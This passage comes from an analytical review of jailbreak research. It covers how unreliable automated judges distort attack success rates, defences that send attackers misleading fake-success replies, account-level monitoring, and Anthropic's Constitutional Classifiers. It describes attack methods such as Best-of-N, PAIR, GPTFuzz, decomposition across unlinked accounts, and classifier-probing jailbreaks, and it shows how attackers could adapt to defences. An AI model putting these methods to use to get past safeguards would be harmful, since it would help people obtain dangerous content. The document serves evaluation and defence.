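This gives 0.50 for both Systems A and B. But the correction needs accurate error rates for each system, and small mistakes in them matter a great deal when successes are rare. If the tester in the 10,000-attempt example estimated the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, more than twice the true one. An estimate of 6% would give a negative rate. To estimate an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point, a tester would need people to label roughly 1,800 harmless replies.

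The correction also becomes unreliable as the judge approaches chance. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so any error in the reported rate becomes ten times as large.

When it isn't feasible to measure the judge's errors, we can still use the formula to tell whether the reported rate is likely too high or too low. According to Lee and colleagues, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The crossover point is $\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR})$, which is one third for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. An attack paper that reports a 95% ASR with such a judge may slightly understate its result, while a defence paper that reports 6% probably overstates the remaining risk.

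### Human labels for 6,642 flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues measured judge errors directly. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The attacks were:

- direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged and draws several replies
- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
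- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of the prompt up to 10,000 times and keeps whatever works

A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply, and people labelled only the replies it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and used a labelling service for the other 4,272. The scale ran from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

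People rated 1,437 (22%) of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so 78% of StrongREJECT's flags in this set were wrong. That share would probably be different for another mix of attacks, since some attacks and requests supplied many more of the replies than others. The paper's text swaps the two percentages and describes the set as relatively balanced.

Schwinn and colleagues then gave the replies to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge. For part of the analysis, they used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each attack and model, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better than guessing. On replies to direct prompting, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 3 27B.

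A different threshold would not have made the judges reliable. Schwinn and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

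### How far near-chance accuracy applies

The paper's title and summary overstate its result when they suggest that judges perform close to chance in attack tests generally, because the researchers used only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. As a judge, StrongREJECT would have called every reply harmful and scored exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however well it did on other replies. Any judge that resembles StrongREJECT would also score near 50%.

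The filter also removed the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 100. 22 of the flagged replies are harmful. A second judge recognises all the refusals but guesses on the flagged replies. It is right on 50% of the flagged replies and 95% of all replies.

Judges are more accurate in tests without this filter. The HarmBench classifier, which scored between 45% and 58% in the examples above, judged 90% of Gao's 596 replies correctly. That score may be too high, because the replies came from the set its developers had used to validate it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers deliberately included many replies that judges disagreed about. Of the 132 replies that people could clearly label as harmful or safe, GPT-4o judged 103 correctly (78%) and Llama Guard 102 (77%).

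The filter weakens the finding about false successes less, because declared successes come from the replies that look harmful, which are the ones Schwinn and colleagues examined. In the example with 1,000 replies, the guessing judge flags 50, only 11 of which are harmful. An attack study using this judge would report an ASR of 5% when the true figure was 2.2%, even though the judge's accuracy was 95%.

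The labellers also assessed whether the model had tried to comply, not whether its answer was correct. Malicious code that would never run could count as harmful, and so could a partial answer with heavy caveats. A confirmed success is a stricter standard because it requires harmful content that someone could use, so the share of flagged replies that meet it might be even lower than 22%.

However, some of the judges' "errors" may be differences of definition. A judge that labels a reply harmful only if it contains detailed instructions would disagree with a labeller who counted partial compliance as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues warn more generally that nobody can say how accurate a study's judge is until the study defines success precisely.

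### Best-of-N and the judge's mistakes

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision.

With up to 10,000 attempts per goal, even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 1,000 could produce about ten false flags for a goal on which the attack never worked. A standard evaluation counts the goal as achieved after the first flag.

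Text augmentation, the attack that overtook ADV-LLM in tests by Feng and colleagues, works in essentially the same way. One of their judges was the HarmBench classifier, so some of the steep rise in the attack's success rate between 1 and 1,000 attempts may come from the judge. Beyer and colleagues scored their resampling experiments with StrongREJECT, so the same doubt applies to some of the 37 percentage points gained by resampling.

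However, the correction may understate how well Best-of-N works. Multiplying by precision estimates how often a single flagged reply is real. If an attack produces 30 flagged replies for the same goal, the chance that at least one is real could be much higher, and an attacker who can read the replies needs only one. The corrected figure is a fair estimate of how often a declared success was real, but not of how often the attack could have worked within 10,000 attempts.

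Schwinn and colleagues describe Best-of-N as "implicit judge hacking", but the attack only creates many chances for the judge to make a mistake, without targeting its weaknesses. GCG-REINFORCE more plausibly exploits the judge, because its search uses the judge's scores and can favour whatever raises them. The results for JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.64 for GCG, which gets no feedback from a judge, and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. This is only weak evidence, since it covers one judge and one model. Researchers might settle the question by running the same search with and without the judge's feedback, then having people label random samples of all the replies, flagged or not.

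### Did the attacks make answers more harmful?

Schwinn and colleagues also followed the attacks as they progressed. People's ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, though one might expect later replies to be more harmful if optimising a prompt works. The judges' accuracy also stayed roughly flat, and their scores showed no consistent rise.

The filter probably explains much of this, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Suppose that early in an attack, StrongREJECT flags 10 of 1,000 replies, and 2 of those are harmful. Later it flags 500 of 1,000, and 100 of those are harmful. The attack now produces 50 times as many harmful replies, but a graph of the harmful share of flagged replies would be flat, because that share is 20% both times.

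The result is still consistent with an explanation that Beyer and colleagues had proposed, and the two research teams overlap. Beyer and colleagues suggested that optimisation mainly stops the model from refusing and does little to make its answers more harmful. If that's right, the scores from a judge that mostly detects refusal will rise steadily throughout an attack, including on goals where the model has stopped refusing but still gives nothing useful.

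### Judges that miss real successes

Judge errors can lower reported success rates as well as inflate them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasive replies, compliance and gibberish. The share labeled compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the judges. On 900 replies from another model, one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled none as compliance. It still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals.

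The small judges mostly put harmful answers in the "evasive" category. Bin Safi suggests that they reacted to how the answers were framed, because many of the attacks asked for the answer as fiction or as an account of the past, and the grading instructions mentioned fiction as a sign of evasion. Human labels on samples from the two sets implied compliance rates of about 27% and 28%, well above the reference judge's 17% and 15% on the same replies. The human estimates are rough because they rest on fewer than 100 replies from each set.

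A company that tested a guarded system with such a judge could conclude that its guard stopped every attack. Bin Safi's remedy is simply to publish how many replies each judge put in each category. If a judge never uses "compliance" while others use it for a fifth of the same replies, it probably can no longer detect compliance. It also helps to report the non-refusal rate (the share of replies that weren't refusals) alongside the compliance rate, because leaving out the three small judges that failed in this way narrowed the range of compliance rates much more than the range of non-refusal rates.

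### More flags, easier questions and more judges

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real and the errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real success, and ten have a 92% chance of including at least one. But errors on the same request are often not independent, so all ten flags could be wrong for the same reason. Having a person read the ten replies is a better check than counting them.

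Another suggestion is to test only on requests that judges handle well. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge and published them as ReliableBench. Average judge accuracy rose from 57% to 70% (a caption gives the starting point as 53%). Part of that gain must come from selecting the requests with the best results, and a judge with 70% accuracy is still weak. The selection could also drop subtle harms, such as propaganda, because they are hard to judge. An ASR on ReliableBench is easier to trust than one on the full set, but it covers fewer requests.

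Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the more basic step of evaluating the judge separately for each target system and each attack. This takes more labelling than a single accuracy figure, but without it the 0.46 and 0.60 in their example would look like a real difference in safety.

Another option is to add more judges, which helps most when each judge is fairly accurate and their mistakes are independent. If three judges make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the vote is right about 57% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

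Schwinn and colleagues found signs that the judges make the same mistakes. They scored agreement from 0, when the judges split evenly, to 1, when all the judges gave the same verdict. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't clearly align them with the human ratings either.

Schwinn and colleagues got a similar result when they tested individual judges on replies that every other judge had got wrong. Three judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on these replies. The researchers compiled the hardest cases into JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies that developers can use to check new judges.

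The filter may exaggerate this result too. StrongREJECT had already mistaken every harmless reply in the set for a successful attack, so the set probably contains an unusually large share of replies that judges in general get wrong. A panel might do better on a random sample of an attack's output. But it would still count a harmless reply as a success if several of its judges made the same mistake, so people need to check some of the unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

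## Refusals compared with misleading replies: what a visible block tells the attacker

Attackers depend on automated judges as much as testers do. An attack loop that tries thousands of prompts needs software to pick out the replies worth reading, and a judge that accepts harmless replies wastes the attacker's time. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes that defenders exploit this. When a guard catches a harmful reply, instead of refusing, the system would send a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak.

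### The guard, the judge and the truth

Soosahabi and Namsani describe each attempt with three yes-or-no variables:

- whether the main model's reply is harmful
- whether the guard flags that reply
- whether the attacker's judge accepts what the attacker receives as a success

The guard in this model reads replies before the attacker sees them. If it flags one, the attacker gets a refusal, and the model assumes that the judge always recognises a refusal as a failure. A real success therefore needs a harmful reply that the guard misses and the judge accepts. Let $q$ be the share of replies that are harmful, $b$ the guard's miss rate, and $c$ the share of real successes that the judge overlooks. The chance of a real success on each attempt is

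$$q \times b \times (1-c)$$

The worst case for the defender is $q = 1$, where every prompt would draw a harmful reply if the guard did not intervene. Each attempt then fails with probability $1 - b(1-c)$. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - b(1-c))^N$$

With $b$ = 1% and $c$ = 10%, each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 60% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. This formula estimates how many attempts an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through, while the existence proofs described earlier show only that such a prompt exists.

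The attempts don't all have to be equally promising, but the chance of finding a candidate must not shrink towards zero as the search goes on, which it might in practice. A guard with a 1% miss rate could miss 1% of harmful replies on every topic, or all of them on one topic in 100 and none on the rest. In the second case, an attacker interested in one of the other 99 topics could try forever without success.

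Multiplying $b$ by $1-c$ also assumes that the guard and the judge make independent mistakes on harmful replies. In the paper's simulations with Llama Guard as the guard and refusals as the response, the estimated success rate after 100 attempts was between 95% and nearly 100% when any of five other models was the attacker's judge. It fell to 0.1% when Llama Guard was also the judge, presumably because the judge rejected the same harmful replies that the guard had missed. Putting Llama Guard's average miss rate into the formula for both roles would give 99.9%.

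The worst case also excludes prompts that have become harmless. If every reply is harmful, every reply the guard lets through is a miss, and every success the judge reports is real. Suppose instead that only 10% of replies are harmful, the guard blocks 1% of the harmless ones, and the judge counts 5% of the harmless ones that get through as successes. Only about 2% of the reported successes would then be real, even though the system sends nothing misleading.

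### What the attacker learns from a refusal

In the formula, the hundredth attempt has the same chance of success as the first, so the attacker learns from 99 refusals only that those attempts failed. This is still useful because the attacker can discard them without further work and check only the remaining replies. Soosahabi and Namsani also argue that refusals guide the search towards better prompts, but the formula doesn't depend on that claim and can't be used to test it.

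Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*. They ran PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites failed prompts, against an input filter. The cumulative success rate rose from 12% at the first step to 100% at the fifth. But the figures cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the rate had to reach 100% whether or not the refusals helped. A proper test would compare attackers who see the filter's verdicts with attackers who don't.

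Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They study attackers who split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and send them from accounts the provider can't connect. An attacker who learned from which requests the system allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. Sun and colleagues point out that a block doesn't show whether the request was harmful. However, this attacker only needs to know which requests pass.

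### Replies that look like success

Misleading replies make it harder for the attacker to discard failures. Let $g$ be the share of them that the attacker's judge accepts. In the worst case, where every original reply is harmful, the share of accepted replies that are real successes is

$$\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + g(1-b)}$$

With the same guard and judge as before and $g$ = 50%, this is $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.495)$, or just under 1.8%. An attacker who can verify only one accepted reply therefore has less than a 1.8% chance of success, however many prompts the loop sends, compared with a 60% chance after 100 attempts when the guard returned refusals.

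The real successes are still there, though. In 100 attempts the judge would accept about 50 replies, and an attacker who checked all of them would have the same 60% chance as before of finding at least one. The defence works by making the attacker check an average of about 56 accepted replies for each real success.

It also depends heavily on the guard, since the system sends a misleading reply only when the guard flags something. In the table, $c$ is fixed at 10% and $g$ at 50%. The last two columns give the highest chance the attacker can reach with any number of attempts.

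| Guard's miss rate | Refusals, 100 attempts | Misleading replies, 1 check | Misleading replies, 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 99% | 8.7% | 36% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 17% | 60% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 64% | 99% |

With a guard that misses half of all harmful replies, even an attacker who can make only one check will probably succeed.

Judges are easy to mislead. Soosahabi and Namsani built their replies from a cooperative opening, a passage of about 200 words and a follow-up question. Software shuffled the words of the request and had a model expand the result into the passage, so that it stayed on topic without answering. Six judges scored 500 of these replies. Their average acceptance rates ranged from 43% for the HarmBench classifier to 98% for Llama Guard, so the 50% in the example is near the low end.

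The same judges missed between 1% and 21% of 500 truly harmful replies. They would probably miss a larger share in real attacks, because the researchers used only replies that at least four of the six judges had scored highly, and rewrote the 47 that fell short until they qualified.

The model was run with these error rates for 30 pairs of guard and judge, assuming 100 attempts and one check. With misleading replies, the attack success rate was at most 16.5%, and it was below 10% for 27 of the pairs.

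Producing a misleading reply also carries a risk. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they told a model with its refusals removed to write a misleading reply. The model sometimes ignored the instruction and wrote genuinely harmful content.

### Tests on 50 goals

Soosahabi and Namsani then ran three attack programs, PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo, on the first 50 goals in AdvBench. GPTFuzz adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until it fails. AutoDAN-Turbo looks for jailbreak strategies that score well and reuses them. GPTFuzz and PAIR had up to 50 rounds per goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo had 20.

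The targets were Vicuna 13B, an open chat model from 2023, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Llama Guard 3 8B checked each reply and triggered either a refusal or a misleading reply. A success counted as real only if the reply contained harmful content that someone could act on. Two newer language models checked the claimed successes that did not come from misleading replies, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

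| Attack | Target | Refusals: claimed | Refusals: real | Misleading replies: claimed | Misleading replies: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3, refusals removed | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR | Llama 3, refusals removed | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3, refusals removed | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

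Across all six rows, refusals led to 84 claimed successes, of which 41 were real. Misleading replies led to 217, of which one was real. Anyone who counted only claimed successes would have concluded that the misleading replies made the system much less safe.

The attacks mostly failed because they stopped too early. Against Vicuna, GPTFuzz ran for 6.8 rounds on average when it received misleading replies and 37.5 when it received refusals. Each run ended at the first claimed success, so the experiments resemble a case where the attacker can check only one reply. They don't measure what would happen if the attacker read that reply, saw it was useless and resumed the search.

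On Vicuna, by contrast, AutoDAN-Turbo accepted only five misleading replies and usually ran for nearly all of its 20 rounds. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the misleading replies distorted the scores it uses to choose strategies. That may be right, but real successes fell only from three to zero, which could easily be chance. Any result of zero successes in 50 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The fall in real successes across all six comparisons is stronger evidence.

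Both target models were old by the time of these tests, but the target may have mattered less than the guard in the runs where the guard's blocks led to refusals. In those runs, GPTFuzz had 10 real successes on each target and PAIR had 5 on each, even though one of the targets never refused on its own.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar defence on six models, including the newer GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-mini. When the main model refuses, their software writes a harmless reply and revises it until a separate judge rates it harmful. Averaged over the six models and four test sets, the defence cut the success rate of DAGR, which attacks with single prompts, from 78% to 21%, and that of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, from 85% to 42%. On GPT-5-mini with HarmBench goals, DAGR's rate fell from 32% to 3% and X-Teaming's from 54% to 29%.

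Those figures come from the attack programs' own reports. An attack program misled by a fake success would report it as real, so the falling rates make sense only if the researchers removed the misleading replies from the count.

Soosahabi and Namsani work for Keysight, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Keysight's *Breaking LLMs with Fuzzing* (2026) describes fuzzing as a core part of the company's security testing and mentions its dedicated fuzzing products. The researchers have published materials from the project, which should make the tests easier for others to repeat.

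### Attackers who expect misleading replies

An attacker who knows about this defence can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani simulated this by combining their six judges into a panel. Under the most lenient rule, the panel accepted 71% of misleading replies and overlooked 3% of truly harmful ones. Under the strictest rule, it accepted only 8% of misleading replies but overlooked 18% of truly harmful ones.

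On their own numbers, the attacker gains far more than it loses from a stricter panel, although they present it as a trade-off because it discards more real successes. With a guard that misses 5% of harmful replies, the highest possible success rate with one check rises from 6.7% under the lenient rule to 35% under the strict one. With five checks, it rises from 29% to 88%. A strict panel might do worse in a real attack, where harmful replies are often disguised as fiction or role-play and are harder for judges to recognise.

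In a live test against Vicuna, the researchers warned PAIR's judge about misleading replies and required each apparent success to work on at least two of three repeats. The judge still accepted 37 replies as successes, of which 35 were misleading and two were real, compared with five real successes when the system sent refusals. Misleading replies may still help against a forewarned attacker, but a difference of three in 50 is too small to confirm this.

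A newer judge may not help the attacker detect misleading replies either. Zhao and colleagues had 100 of their misleading replies rated from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful request, and the average was 4.52 from GPT-5 and 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini. But some of these replies consist of a meaningless string and a false claim that it contains encoded instructions.

Other misleading replies are meant to waste the attacker's time. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give attackers vague answers that keep the conversation going, then measure how much effort the attackers spend. They report that the defence held up against an attacker who adapted to it, but the main models they tested were older ones such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

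All of these defences are weaker if the attacker can check results without a judge. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude settings where direct checks are easy, such as an attempt to steal a key, which the attacker can simply try. Someone who asks for malicious code can often run it to see whether it works. Checking instructions for making a weapon is slower and more dangerous, so misleading replies should be more useful there.

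Even when a direct check exists, an automated attacker may not use it well. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted fake secrets in an application and let an autonomous hacking agent attack it. The agent reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and on 20 of those 30 it had not found any working way in.

### When the guard flags the wrong person

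A misleading reply is worse than a refusal for someone who asked a legitimate question. After a refusal, the person knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A misleading reply looks like an answer, so a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose might not realise the system has withheld the information.

If a system answers flagged requests with misleading replies, most of the people who receive them could have done nothing wrong. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the guard misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the misleading replies would be sent in response to harmless requests.

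Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on ordinary users, and say that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary. They think misleading replies may suit systems in which software agents deal only with each other. Zhao and colleagues found that their defence left scores unchanged on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about things like length and format. But such instructions give a model little reason to refuse. A better test would use harmless questions about drugs, weapons or computer security, which models and guards sometimes mistake for harmful ones.

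One compromise is to refuse at first and mislead only after repeated flags. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a user who sends ten harmless requests has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags. The errors won't be independent for a security researcher, whose questions all resemble attacks, but this approach would still protect most people from being misled by mistake. The provider would have to look at more than one request at a time.

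### Watching many requests together

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated attack beat two deployed classifiers using only whether each input was flagged. The attack took about 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 to beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, alongside other layers of defence. Its researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

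Bans and query limits reduce the number of attempts, $N$, in the formula. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success, a limit of ten attempts keeps the attacker's chance of at least one success to 8.6%, compared with 60% for 100 attempts. But using ten accounts with ten attempts each would raise that chance back to 60%.

Replacing accounts becomes a serious expense at the scale of the UK AISI attack. If the provider flagged half of 800,000 queries and banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 4,000 accounts. That would stop most individuals but perhaps not a well-funded organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

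Banning accounts after a few flags would also ban harmless heavy users. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests gets ten flags on average, so a ban at the tenth flag would remove more than half of these users. Providers have milder options than a ban. Anthropic's usage policy also allows warnings, slower access and temporary suspension when the company suspects a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*.

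An attacker also learns something from a ban, but less than from a refusal, because a ban comes after many requests and doesn't show which of them the guard flagged. If the system also sends refusals, the attacker already knows which requests were flagged.

A provider dealing with attackers who use many accounts has to recognise which accounts belong together. Payment details and network addresses can help, but attackers can disguise them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used logs of real chatbot conversations to test whether the requests alone are enough to link accounts. The campaigns in this test were also attempts to copy a model. The monitor compared each week's traffic with earlier weeks and looked for groups of accounts whose requests were unusual in the same way.

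On 17 weeks of data not used in its design, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost none. However, the campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of all monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty campaign accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

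Harmless groups of accounts can also look like a campaign. In Khilar's development tests, groups of three or ten accounts that ran a standard set of maths questions triggered one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. Safety researchers who run a public jailbreak benchmark from several accounts could presumably trigger a similar monitor.

An attack loop aimed at a guard may be easier to find than a copying campaign, because it collects flags that ordinary users rarely get. Khilar's monitor used only the content of requests and ignored flags. Sun and colleagues studied attacks that are harder to detect because no single request has to be harmful. They tested ten defences, requiring each to block no more than 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None stopped the attacks within those limits. Sun and colleagues conclude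 that providers need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones or control over how people use the answers.

Even a provider that can see the whole pattern of a user's activity may not know whether the user intends harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts over work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be sure whether they intended harm.

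## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a pass judged by the answers it yields

Constitutional Classifiers, one of the two defences that UK AISI's automated attack beat, are guards that Anthropic runs on its Claude models, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays outside testers to attack them, but getting a prompt past the guards is not enough to earn payment. The tester has to get answers to a set of harmful questions, and a grader compares those answers with what a model without safeguards would have written.

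### The first version

The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what the guard should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's announcement of February 2025 gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe using a language model without safety training to write harmful and harmless prompts and answers based on the rules. They added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained the guards on the whole collection.

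One guard read the prompt, and a second read only the answer. After each new token, the second guard estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They had about two months to get answers to ten harmful questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype was too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

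One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens, including harmful text, reach the tester after the output guard had correctly flagged the answer.

A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much less strict. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions for participants to try to get answered. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to supply parts of one answer.

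### Two stages and two meanings of "flagged"

Later testing found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful when a guard read it alone. The January 2026 system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) therefore relies on the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The existing prompt guard could do this without special training, but the new system needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of guards because a fairly large model now had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

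To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. In their first two-stage design, this classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to one roughly three times its size. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the total compute because it ran on all the exchanges.

The final system replaces the small model with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it to an estimate of harm. Because Claude computes the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The whole system uses 3.5% of the computation of the old pair of guards.

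If the probe's score crosses its threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a way of writing a probability in which zero means a 50% chance of harm and positive numbers mean a higher chance. Suppose the probe gives 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined score is −0.25, or about 44%. With a cut-off of 50%, the system lets this exchange pass even though the first stage flagged it.

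The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused, so more than 99% of first-stage flags don't lead to a block. Treating the flag rate as the refusal rate would overstate refusals by a factor of 110.

A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computation, while a false alarm from the second stage leaves a user without an answer, so the probe's threshold can be much lower. But a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the second stage, which can therefore correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses.

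Anthropic has since added a check that gives the word a third meaning. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates each conversation, including its priority for human review. Claude does this after it has replied, so this kind of flag comes too late to block the reply.

### Did refusals fall from 0.38% to 0.05%?

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase over the refusals that Claude already made, in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new guard refused over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, and the guard would have been right to refuse those.

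Cunningham and colleagues also measured their rebuild of the old design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%. The final system refused 0.05%, about a third less. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038% and the first two-stage design 0.036%, both lower than the final system, which uses the least compute of the four.

### Scoring an answer against an unguarded model

To score an attack, Anthropic first has models without safeguards answer each target question. A language model turns these answers into a rubric, a list of the key details a full answer would contain. Another model then checks how many of these details appear in the answer the tester obtained. The answer counts if it earns at least half of the unguarded model's score.

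For instance, if an unguarded model typically earned 12 points on a question, a tester would need 6. A 5-point answer that might help someone would therefore count as a failure, while a 6-point answer missing the one essential step would count as a success.

The newer tests use eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" is a single attack that gets more than five of them answered to this standard. Anthropic looks at several questions together because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because whatever worked on the first step also works on the rest, so the steps are no longer independent.

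This standard is much harder to meet than a pass. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the first bounty programme and ran them on several versions of the system:

| System | Prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no guards | about 16% |
| Safety training, no guards | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input guard | 2% |
| Safety training and both guards | 0.5% |

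About 84% of the prompts would have failed even without the guards. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guards, the same drift that produces misleading results in an attack loop. The full system stopped 99.5% of all the prompts, but that figure includes the many that would have failed anyway. Of the prompts that could do harm, the system stopped roughly 97%.

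In a separate automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training but no guards, compared with 14% in the earlier test. The rate was probably higher mainly because the researchers had first discarded every prompt that failed on an unguarded model. The test also used a newer Claude and a lower standard, under which an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer. With both guards, 4.4% of attacks succeeded.

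### High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Anthropic ran paid testing on each of the four designs. Since the amount of testing varied, Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the old pair of guards, which is $13 / 695 \approx 0.0187$ per thousand, or about one for every 53,000 queries.

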